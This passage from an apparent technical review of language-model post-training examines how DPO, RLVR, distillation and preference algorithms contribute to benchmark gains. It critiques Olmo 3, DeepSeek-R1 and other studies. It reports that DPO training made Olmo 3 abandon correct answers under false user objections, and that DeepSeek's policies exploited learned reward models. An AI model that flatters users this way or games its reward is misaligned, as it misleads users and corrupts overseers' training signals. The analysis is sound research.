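| Average of ten tests | 70.1 | 72.7 | 71.9 | 74.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
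| BigBenchHard | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |

In training order, DPO adds 2.6 points to the average score and RLVR then adds 1.4. RLVR applied directly after SFT adds 1.8 points, which leaves 2.2 for DPO. The two effects are nearly additive, and since each score comes from a single run, the 0.4-point overlap could be chance. Ettinger and colleagues write that RLVR brought greater improvements after DPO than directly after SFT. On average, RLVR's improvement was smaller after DPO, though the final score was higher.

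On individual tests, the gain credited to each stage depends much more on the order of the stages. On AIME 2025, RLVR added 4.8 points after SFT but only 1.5 after DPO, so the gains from RLVR and DPO largely overlap there. On BigBenchHard, RLVR lowered the score slightly without DPO but raised it by 3.1 points after DPO. On IFEval, RLVR added 6.4 points after DPO, 2.0 of which made up for what DPO had lost.

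Ettinger and colleagues did not try DPO after RLVR. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five training paths, including that order.

RLVR's share of the gains also depends on how long it runs. The institute later extended the 32B model's RLVR run from 750 to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. The model's score rose from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench, Pyatkin and colleagues' test of unfamiliar constraints, but fell from 74.2 to 69.1 on AlpacaEval 2.

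### What judge-ranked pairs added

For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without long reasoning, the institute combined delta-learning pairs with pairs ranked by GPT-4.1. It tested different kinds of preference data on a 7B checkpoint.

| Preference data | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Data from OLMo 2, the previous generation | 55.5 |
| New judge-ranked pairs | 55.4 |
| The same, always including weak models | 56.3 |
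| The same, also rejecting the worst response | 57.4 |
| Delta learning | 57.6 |
| Delta learning and judge-ranked pairs | 60.4 |

Stronger models wrote the responses in the new pairs and a newer judge rated them, but the average score did not improve. Ettinger and colleagues think the responses were too uniformly good to provide a contrast. Making the rejected responses worse then added 2.0 points with the same judge.

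Adding judge-ranked pairs to delta learning raised the average score by 2.8 points. About 70% of that gain came from BigBenchHard, where the score rose from 49.5 to 66.9. The other eight tests improved by an average of 1.0 point, mostly on IFEval and AlpacaEval 2. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of data complement each other, and they may well be right, but the size of the benefit depends heavily on one test.

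The institute also limited how much longer a chosen response could be than a rejected one in the chat data. This lowered mathematics scores after DPO, yet the 7B model ended up better after RLVR. In a table of scores by training stage, the shorter responses would appear as a loss from DPO, and their later benefit would appear as a gain from RLVR.

### A side effect outside the benchmarks

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested whether Olmo 3 7B Instruct keeps a correct answer when a user wrongly objects to it. They used 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. They tried 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim that a textbook disagrees, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

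| Olmo 3 7B Instruct checkpoint | Switched to a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|
| After SFT | 12.5 |
| After DPO | 31.6 |
| After RLVR | 33.0 |
| SFT, then DPO on delta-learning pairs only | 38.1 |
| SFT, then DPO on judge-ranked pairs only | 21.1 |
| SFT, then more SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3 |

The rate more than doubled at the DPO stage, and delta-learning pairs raised it about three times as much as judge-ranked pairs. This is probably because the two teachers differed. Qwen3 32B gave in to 13.6% of the objections and Qwen3 0.6B to 0.6%. The student learned to be more like the first and less like the second, and its rate ended far above both, as the Llama model's had with bold headings. When Blank and colleagues reversed the pairs, the student's rate fell to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of teachers, the logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in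 the student's rate.

Inspecting the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 examples had more than one user turn, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 examples. None of those 11 showed the model giving in to a false correction. Removing the 60,000 pairs that an attribution method linked most closely to the behaviour didn't reduce it.

With Tülu 3's original preference data, DPO lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts and the SFT checkpoint but replaced the responses with delta-learning pairs, DPO raised the rate to 27.0%. DPO therefore doesn't always raise the rate. A judge that picks from many models' responses is less likely to consistently favour one teacher's habits.

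The result does not show a general rise in agreeableness. When the user named a particular wrong option, the SFT model already gave in 97.5% of the time, and DPO barely changed that rate. Blank and colleagues also trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

In the same study, ordinary accuracy on MMLU did not reveal the problem, rising from 56.3% to 57.5% at the DPO stage. A benchmark average doesn't measure behaviour that none of its tests cover. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found another example in how Olmo 3 evaluates sources. A measure of how well the model distinguishes coherent from incoherent descriptions of methods rose from 0.44 after SFT to 0.61 after the longer RLVR run, but the corresponding measure for fabricated statistics stayed close to zero throughout.

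Averages can also hide changes in individual test scores. Replacing OLMo 2's preference data with the first version of the new judge-ranked pairs changed the average by only 0.1 points, but raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 12.3 points and lowered the IFEval score by 3.7.

### Gains from other developers' models

Olmo 3's preference stage needed no reward model of its own, but Alibaba used one in training Qwen3, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Qwen3 Takes On DeepSeek-R1*. That reward model learned from human preference data. Alibaba's Qwen team lists four post-training stages: SFT on long reasoning, reinforcement learning for reasoning, training to answer with or without reasoning, and general reinforcement learning. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the flagship models went through all four, while Alibaba trained the small ones by distillation.

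Human preferences and a reward model may therefore have contributed to Olmo 3's gains through Qwen3 32B's responses. Qwen3 32B also influenced the final stage, reinforcement learning, by grading Olmo 3's open-ended chat responses.

The teachers in Geng and colleagues' experiment were also less weak than their averages suggest. Qwen 2.5 3B scored about the same as Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint overall, but 63.1 against 31.2 on MATH. The student's rise to 42.6 on MATH could therefore be partly ordinary transfer from a model that was better at math. Alibaba had trained the Qwen 2.5 family in math and other skills with over a million SFT examples and several stages of reinforcement learning, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024).

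Transfer of that kind doesn't explain every gain. Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7 on GSM8K, just below the student's 76.0, yet training the student on pairs with the 3B model's answers as chosen and a 1B model's as rejected raised its score to 81.5. But when Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with its own answers as chosen and a 3B model's as rejected, its average score rose only from 63.9 to 64.3. Meta had already fully post-trained the 8B model, so it may have had less room to improve. Still, the large gains came with chosen responses from another developer's model.

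A developer with access to strong models can evidently make large gains from preference training without building a reward model or paying for labels. How much of those gains depends on the teachers' post-training is unknown. Measuring it would require generating the chosen responses with Qwen3 32B before and after each of its training stages, and Alibaba has not released even the base version of that model. Alibaba also discloses little about its data, and Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* gives it a score of zero for explaining how it acquires the data used to build its models.

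## DeepSeek-R1 and later reports that reward by automatic checks

Some of the reasoning examples in Olmo 3's SFT data came from R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Tülu 3 had applied RLVR only after SFT and DPO, whereas DeepSeek used rewards from automatic checks to train a base model with 671 billion parameters, without demonstrations or preference data. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training.

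### Checks for reasoning, reward models for the rest

DeepSeek called this model R1-Zero. Its reward had two parts with equal weight. One depended on whether the final answer matched the known answer or the code passed its tests, and the other on whether the response marked off its reasoning in the required format. At each training step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions. GRPO then compared each response's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other responses to the same question:

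$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Training makes responses with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and only correctness counts, the correct ones get an $A_i$ of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, the rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the question. If the model answers a question correctly 1% of the time, it has only about a 15% chance of getting at least one correct answer in 16 attempts.

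The method therefore needs a base model that sometimes succeeds. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved meaningfully on AIME, but models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did. Size was not the only factor, because Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% with the same kind of training, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own chat version.

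DeepSeek says it avoided learned reward models in reasoning tasks because the policy learned to exploit their errors during long training runs (reward hacking), and because retraining the reward model to keep up would have taken more compute and complicated the process. DeepSeek also tried reward models that score each step of a solution, but found it hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct.

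The published evidence of reward hacking is a chart in which scores from a helpfulness reward model rise while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, falls. The chart supports the general concern about reward hacking, but that reward model was trained on non-reasoning questions. The chart therefore doesn't show how a reward model built for mathematics would have done, and DeepSeek doesn't report a run with one.

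DeepSeek did use reward models to train the finished R1 on requests without a checkable answer. It trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier chat model, judged each pair four times with the responses in random order, and DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

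### What the stages show

R1-Zero's output mixed languages and was hard to read, so DeepSeek built R1 in four further stages. The table also includes DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model but had different post-training.

| | V3 | R1-Zero | SFT on a few thousand examples | Reasoning RL | SFT on 800,000 examples | Final RL (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
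| Codeforces rating | 1134 | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IFEval | 86.1 | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Arena Hard | 85.5 | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 70.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Training with automatic checks as the reward improved the skills those checks tested. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored almost twice as high as DeepSeek-V3 on AIME, a math competition, but far lower on instruction following and chat.

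DeepSeek restarted from the base model for the second round of SFT, so the columns are not successive stages of one model. The model in that column, which scored 78.1 on AIME, was therefore fine-tuned by imitation alone. About 600,000 of its 800,000 training examples were reasoning responses from the model in the previous column, and DeepSeek had kept only the correct ones. Reinforcement learning had improved the model that wrote those responses, and automatic checks had selected many of them, so the score can't be credited entirely to the SFT stage.

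The final stage raised AlpacaEval 2 by 25.5 points and Arena Hard by 16.7. Reward models probably account for much of this, since they were first used in that stage and the earlier reasoning stage had barely improved chat. However, DeepSeek gives no scores from just before the last 400 steps. DeepSeek-V3 judged the training pairs for the helpfulness reward model using Arena Hard's judging prompt. The reward model therefore learned the benchmark's criteria, which may have inflated the Arena Hard gain, much as training on IFEval's templates inflated IFEval scores.

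### Distillation against direct reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also trained two versions of Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller base model from Alibaba. It trained one with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and science problems, and the other with SFT on the 800,000 examples made for R1. GPQA Diamond, in the table below, is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Training of the 32B model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
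|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Distillation was better on all four tests. The 25.6-point gap on AIME is about eight of its 30 problems. This is good evidence that a developer with a strong teacher should start with distillation, but it doesn't show that automatic checks are unimportant, because the teacher had acquired much of its ability through them and DeepSeek passed that ability on through examples. The two runs also used different prompts and unmatched amounts of compute. DeepSeek thinks reinforcement learning could substantially improve the distilled models too, but left that work to others.

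### What a more reliable reward changes

R1-Zero improved at mathematics and coding without any preference data, which weakens the case for using such data in those areas. R1 also suggests that reward quality matters. Checking against a known answer produces fewer errors than a learned score, so DeepSeek could train R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, compared with 400 steps for the preference-based rewards.

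That reliability is limited to tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training problems because their correctness was hard to determine. For tasks such as writing, it relied on human-annotated supervised data and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps.

The choice of algorithm seems to have mattered less. In a test on the MATH problems with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default of 0.95 for $\lambda$, which controls how much PPO relies on its value model. When DeepSeek raised $\lambda$ to 1, PPO nearly caught up, and GRPO's main remaining advantage was that it needed less tuning and memory.

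DeepSeek concludes that reasoning depends on hard questions, a reliable checker and enough compute, rather than on large-scale human annotation. Testing how much the checker's reliability matters requires a training run with an unreliable checker.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran that test on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. They trained it with GRPO under different rewards and measured the gain on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

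| What earned the reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own answers | 27.1 |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| The right format, whatever the answer | 13.8 |

Random rewards gave about three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from correct rewards. Without the random-reward run, a developer would have credited the whole gain to the checker. But Shao and colleagues found that random rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

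"Spurious Rewards" traces the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule, which works like PPO's. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to hit the upper limit. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so clipping never stops the token's increases, but it can stop its decreases at 0.72. Because random rewards push in both directions equally often, the token becomes more probable on balance. Training therefore reinforces what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing computer code that it doesn't run, and the share of responses that did this rose from 65% to over 90%.

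Critics have offered several other explanations. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the results to contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) gives the same explanation and searches Qwen2.5 for the layers that retrieve memorised answers. The search treats every question that changed from wrong to right as leaked, which assumes part of what the paper sets out to show.

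*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) replies that none of its training datasets is among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. That makes contamination less likely, though copies of the problems could have entered through web pages. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on only two of the kinds of logic puzzle it tested. Llama almost never reasons in code, so reasoning in code can't explain those gains.

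Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several reinforcement learning papers, including "Spurious Rewards", scored their base models too low compared with official or standardised results. Other evidence suggests that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's starting score understated its ability. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that putting a single solved example in the prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score from 51.0 to 75.4 without any training, a larger gain than the one from random rewards. RLVR on the same example produced an even higher score, so better prompting doesn't explain all of the gain from training.

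These explanations are compatible. Clipping can explain how a random reward changes a model, while memorised answers, familiar ways of reasoning or a low starting score can explain why the change raises its scores. Correct rewards are still useful, since rewarding the correct answer gave the largest gain in the table.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* supports the view that RLVR mostly brings out existing abilities. It finds that RLVR models are more likely than their base models to solve a problem on the first attempt, but the base models solve more problems when given enough attempts. Much of the gain in these cases comes from finding correct solutions more reliably rather than learning to solve new problems.

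DeepSeek published no random-reward run on its own base model, so we don't know how much of R1-Zero's gain came from the checker. But the clipping explanation fits R1 poorly, because DeepSeek set the clipping limit to 10 instead of 0.2 in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, which leaves decreases in probability unlimited. R1 also solved about 75% of AIME 2025, a competition held after R1's release, so memorised test answers can't explain most of its ability.

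### Sixty-nine points or seven

The format of an answer can affect a score because an automatic check has to find the answer before comparing it. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured this effect in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*. They trained the chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on grade-school mathematics twice, requesting and rewarding answers after four hash marks in one run and answers in a box (a typesetting command common in mathematics) in the other. The model gained 69.07 points with hash marks and 6.90 with boxes.

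The two runs ended with similar validation scores but started far apart. In a related evaluation, the untrained model scored 11.1% under a strict rule that counted an answer only if it followed hash marks. It scored about 71% under a lenient rule that accepted the last number in the response when no answer followed hash marks. Training raised both scores to 75.4%, a gain of 64 points under the strict rule and less than 5 under the lenient one. Most of the strict gain therefore came from learning to write the answer after hash marks.

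Removing the hash-mark requirement from the reward, while still rewarding correct answers, cut the average gain from 62.7 to 7.3 points. But SmolLM2, another small model, gained about 30 points with either format because it rarely produced a readable answer in either one at first. Based on human annotators' judgments of which answer each response had settled on, Qwen's answers improved by 2.1 to 4.8 points, depending on how Chang and colleagues counted unclear cases, but the margin of error was too wide to rule out no improvement.

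Training on one format can also make a model worse at following requests for another. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B used hash marks in 95% of responses when asked to. After training with boxes, the rate fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs.

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, found a similar effect in released models. When scored with public evaluation programs, RLVR appeared to raise the scores of four 7B models by an average of 22.5 points on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. When Lyu rescored the same responses with one program that could read answers inside or outside a box, the gain was 4.0 points, so format accounted for 82% of the apparent gain. For a 32B model trained with a different recipe, format accounted for almost none. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, nearly all the readable answers from the base and trained models were already in boxes, and the format effect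 was close to zero.

A format effect can't be larger than the share of correct answers that the check missed at the start, which limits how much of R1-Zero's gain it could explain. Even if the base model's true AIME score had been twice the reported 15.6%, R1-Zero would still have gained about 47 points. The same error could explain much more of a smaller gain, such as RLVR's 3.3 points on GSM8K in Tülu 3.

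### What the reports of 2026 credit

Several 2026 reports attribute their gains to distilling specialist models for mathematics, coding, tool use and other areas into a single model. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* describes Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in January, as the first model built with this method, now called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. DeepSeek later used it for DeepSeek-V4, with more than ten teachers, and Nvidia used it for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

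*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also credits a generative reward model, which writes out a judgment instead of outputting a number as R1's did. DeepSeek trains the same model to judge and to answer, and says that this gives robust scores and better performance with few human annotations. According to the notes *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), the new reward model is for hard-to-verify tasks, so DeepSeek still uses learned rewards where automatic checks don't work. Kili Technology points out that this reward model still needs rubric-guided data.

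DeepSeek combined the specialists through distillation rather than by averaging their weights or training one model on all the tasks with reinforcement learning. It says distillation avoids the loss of performance common with those methods, but gives no scores for them alongside the claim.

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares the student's scores before and after distillation with those of the best teacher on each benchmark. *MOPD* (2026), which applies the same method to the same 309-billion-parameter model, finds that the student matched or beat the corresponding teacher on most benchmarks. This result shows that the teachers' skills can transfer to one model, but not whether reinforcement learning on all the tasks together would have worked as well with the same compute.

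Other strong models are trained differently. According to Interconnects' summary of their reports, GLM-5 goes through reinforcement learning for reasoning, then for agent tasks, then for general ones. Kimi K2.5 is trained on text and images together across several skills. Microsoft also uses specialists for MAI-Thinking-1, but combines them by SFT on their responses, followed by more reinforcement learning. These differences make it hard to argue that multi-teacher distillation is necessary, though they don't show which method is best.

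| Report | Main credit | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Generative reward model | Assertion |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Distillation instead of mixed reinforcement learning | Assertion |
| *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* | Distillation from specialist teachers | Scores before and after, with the best teacher's |
| *MOPD* | Teachers with the same origin as the student | Ablation on a 30B model |

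### How several teachers train one student

In multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student writes its own response to a prompt, and a teacher for that kind of task gives the probability it would have assigned to each possible next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. With one teacher $T(x)$ for each prompt, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid h_t)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid h_t)}{\pi_{T(x)}(v \mid h_t)}\right]$$

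where $h_t$ is the prompt and the response so far, and $v$ runs over all possible next tokens. This is the KL divergence from earlier, with the teacher in place of the reference model.

Suppose the student gives one token a probability of 80% and another 20%, while the teacher gives them 20% and 80%. The natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's is −1.39 for the first token and 1.39 for the second. Some developers use this number directly as a reward for the token the student wrote. The teacher then acts as a reward model that scores every token, whereas an automatic check gives one result for the whole response. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes distilling twelve specialists into a 250-billion-parameter model, argues that scoring every token makes the method much more sample-efficient.

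Developers disagree about the details. DeepSeek says it compares probabilities for the whole vocabulary because scoring only the sampled token often makes training unstable. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a November report on a model with four teachers, compares the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and groups the rest together. It also reverses the direction of the KL divergence.

*MOPD* tested some of these choices on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Scoring only the sampled token worked about as well as comparing the teacher's most likely tokens; results differed by about 2 points or less on every benchmark. Changing the mathematics teacher had a much larger effect. The original teacher had the same origin as the student. Its replacement, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was stronger but had a different output distribution.

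With the stronger teacher, the student's scores on the two most affected benchmarks fell from 51.5 and 65.3 to 45.6 and 51.6 when training scored only the sampled token. When training instead compared the most likely tokens, both scores fell below 1, and training collapsed after about 18 steps. This is one of the few clear ablations of the method. It shows that a better teacher can produce a worse student, just as a more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy. Scoring only the sampled token was also more stable in this test, but the test did not include DeepSeek's full-vocabulary version.

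### Why this blurs attribution

Suppose a student model scores 50 on a coding test, its coding teacher scores 70, and the student scores 69 after distillation. A table of scores by training stage would show the 19-point gain under distillation. But the gain also depends on whatever raised the teacher to 70, which could include demonstrations, unit tests, a reward model and the training algorithm. To divide the credit among them, readers would need a separate account of each teacher's training.

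Some recipes make the sources even harder to separate. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes how MiMo-V2.5, a successor to MiMo-V2-Flash, adds a reward for the outcome to the teachers' signal:

$$A = A_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\,A_{\text{outcome}}$$

Its teachers include SFT models, specialists trained by reinforcement learning, and a frozen copy of the student that limits how far the student drifts. A gain could therefore come from imitation, from a teacher's earlier rewards, or from the student's own rewards. Nemotron 3 Ultra goes through two rounds with refreshed teachers, so a skill gained in the first round may also affect the teachers in the second.

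A developer could still run an ablation on one teacher by training the coding specialist twice with the same SFT data, algorithm and compute, once with unit tests as the reward and once with a learned reward model. Distilling each version into a separate copy of the same student, with all the other teachers unchanged, would show how much the choice of reward affected the final model's coding.

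## A 240-run comparison of training algorithms

Most of the comparisons so far covered two or three algorithms. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight on four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 chat models, and separately tested 20 versions of DPO. All the algorithms ran in one codebase, OXRL, which removes the kind of hidden difference that Engstrom and colleagues found between PPO and TRPO. The roughly 240 runs cost about $700 in computing time.

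Li trained models on GSM8K's training problems and tested them on its held-out ones. SFT trained the models to imitate the dataset's solutions, while the preference methods trained them on pairs of model-written responses. Li updated all the weights in models of up to 3B parameters. At 7B, Li used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones.

The table shows accuracy (%) on GSM8K. IPO is a variant of DPO that pushes the gap between two responses toward a fixed target. KTO trains on single responses marked good or bad, and SGRPO is a version of GRPO that computes its loss token by token.

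| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

The ranking of algorithms reverses between 1.5B and 7B parameters. SimPO goes from last to first, and SFT goes from the best offline method (one that generates no new responses during training) to the worst. Li concludes that experiments on small models don't predict which algorithm will work best on larger ones.

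The algorithms also differed much less on other tests. At 1.5B, the gap between the best and worst was 19.3 points on GSM8K, but 0.54 on the harder MATH problems and 0.47 on an average of three general benchmarks. Li takes this to mean that the choice of algorithm matters mainly on the task used for training. But none of the models were trained on MATH, so the result doesn't show that the algorithms would perform equally well if they had been. Training hardly changed the general benchmark scores, which stayed within 0.3 points of the untrained model's for every trained model, so there was little room for differences between algorithms.

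From these results, Li ranks four choices by their effect: model scale (about 50 points), training paradigm (about 10), online or offline training (about 9) and loss function (about 1).

### Correct answers in the wrong format

Like Chang and colleagues, Li scored answers under both a strict rule, which requires a set format, and a flexible one. The main scores use the strict rule. The 3B figures below come from the original runs, before Li corrected a fault in the random seeds.

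| | 3B, strict | 3B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 10.7 | 62.9 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 18.0 | 44.3 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

Whether SFT helped at 3B depends on the scoring rule, since it raised the strict score by 7 points but lowered the flexible score by 19.

At 7B, DPO ranks first and SimPO fourth of five under the flexible rule. SimPO's flexible score is lower than its strict one, probably because the model kept writing after its answer and the flexible rule extracted a later number. If each method gets the higher of its two scores, SimPO leads DPO by only 0.8 points, or about 11 problems. SFT's drop in rank is better supported, because SFT was the best offline method at 1.5B and the worst at 7B under both rules.

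Alibaba's own results also suggest that Li's scores understate what the models could do. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* gives the 7B chat model 91.6 on GSM8K, higher than any of Li's versions scored after further training. It gives the 3B base model 79.1, while Li gives the 3B chat model 10.7. The evaluations used different prompts, but some of the gains in Li's table probably come from correct answers that were marked wrong before training.

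Alibaba had already post-trained these chat models, including with DPO on about 150,000 pairs for mathematics, coding and similar tasks. Li's experiments therefore measure the effect of a short additional training stage on such a model, which may differ from the same algorithm's effect on a base model.

### What else changed at 7B

Li attributes the reversal to scale rather than LoRA, citing a two-by-two experiment that varied model size (3B or 7B) and training method (full or LoRA). At 3B, switching to LoRA changed the scores by at most 1.6 points. But Li didn't have the hardware to run full training at 7B, so LoRA could still matter at that size.

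The amount of training may have changed too. Runs took about 12 minutes at 3B and at least 330 minutes at 7B, a far larger difference than model size would explain. Li describes the data as "model self-play", which suggests that each model may have produced its own preference pairs. If so, the data also changed with scale.

A simpler explanation for SFT's decline may be that a 7B model was already writing better solutions than the ones it was trained to imitate, which were the same at every model size. Olmo 3 also got worse when it was trained to imitate certain responses, though DPO with the same responses could improve it.

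### SimPO's unusual settings

SimPO's loss depends on $d$, the difference between the average log-probability per token of the chosen response and that of the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta d - \gamma)$$

Training increases $d$ most strongly while $\beta d$ is below $\gamma$, so the ratio $\gamma/\beta$ acts as a target for $d$. Li set $\beta$ to 0.1 and $\gamma$ to 0.5, which makes the target 5. At that target, the tokens of the chosen response would be, on a geometric average, about 150 times as probable as those of the rejected one.

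Li describes the settings as each method's published defaults, but the original paper, *SimPO* (2024), used a $\beta$ of 2.0 or 2.5. Its targets were between 0.12 and 0.8, equivalent to making the chosen tokens 1.1 to 2.2 times as probable. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024) recommends a $\beta$ of 1.0 or 1.5, and *ξ-DPO* (2026) argues that SimPO's results are highly sensitive to this setting. SimPO's poor scores on small models may therefore reflect a badly chosen $\beta$ more than a bad loss function. It remains unclear why the same settings gave the highest strict score at 7B.

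All eight algorithms also used the same learning rate, although the best rate differs between methods. "SimPO" warns that poor tuning may have weakened the baselines in earlier research. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) searched for good settings separately for each method and model. Li considered a separate search too expensive for 20 versions of DPO and unlikely to change the conclusion.

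### Twenty versions of DPO

Li trained the 1.5B model five times with plain DPO and five times with each of 19 alternatives. The table shows the two best, the two worst and plain DPO.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | | |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | 5.1 | −8.1 | 0.020 |
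| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. With 19 comparisons and the usual threshold of 0.05, about one would pass by chance. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons and gives 0.0026. Only SimPO met this stricter threshold, and it performed worse than DPO. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

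The test was too weak to support that conclusion. Given the variation in the table, ORPO would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass it. Li says that five seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference, but if every method varied as much as DPO did, an 80% chance would take roughly 150 runs per method.

ORPO combines a preference loss with ordinary SFT on the chosen response, and its score here is close to SFT's 54.4. Independent evidence also supports ORPO's lead. "SimPO" compared ORPO with DPO on four starting models, training on UltraFeedback. ORPO scored 11 to 20 points higher than DPO on GSM8K for three of the models and 3.5 points lower for the fourth.

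### Three runs that were the same run

Li repeated runs with different random seeds, but all three DPO runs at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18%. OXRL never passed the seeds to PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which shuffles the training examples and uses a seed of zero by default, so every run saw the examples in the same order. Nothing else in these offline runs was random, so the resulting models were identical.

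Li fixed the fault and repeated the offline runs at 1.5B:

| Method | Original score | Corrected runs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.7 | 53.9, 54.0, 55.2 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 52.0, 52.2, 52.5 |
| KTO | 51.7 | 48.9, 51.3, 53.2 |
| DPO | 51.2 | 48.2, 49.4, 49.6 |
| SimPO | 43.4 | 36.9, 38.1, 41.1 |

The average ranking stayed the same, but the original scores for DPO and SimPO were higher than any of their corrected scores. A standard deviation of zero had made the least repeatable results look perfectly reliable. Li did not repeat the 7B runs, so the 7B half of the reversal is based on one independent run per method.

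The corrected error bars are also slightly too small. For most methods, Li calculates the standard deviation by dividing by the number of runs, when the divisor for a sample should be one less. This understates the variation by about 18% with three runs and 29% with two.

In the 20-method comparison, Li reports that 12 methods ended with exactly the same training loss under all five seeds, a sign of the same fault. Yet the results table shows some variation in accuracy for every method, even though identical models should give identical answers under the test's fixed decoding. Li doesn't explain this discrepancy, which makes the p-values hard to trust.

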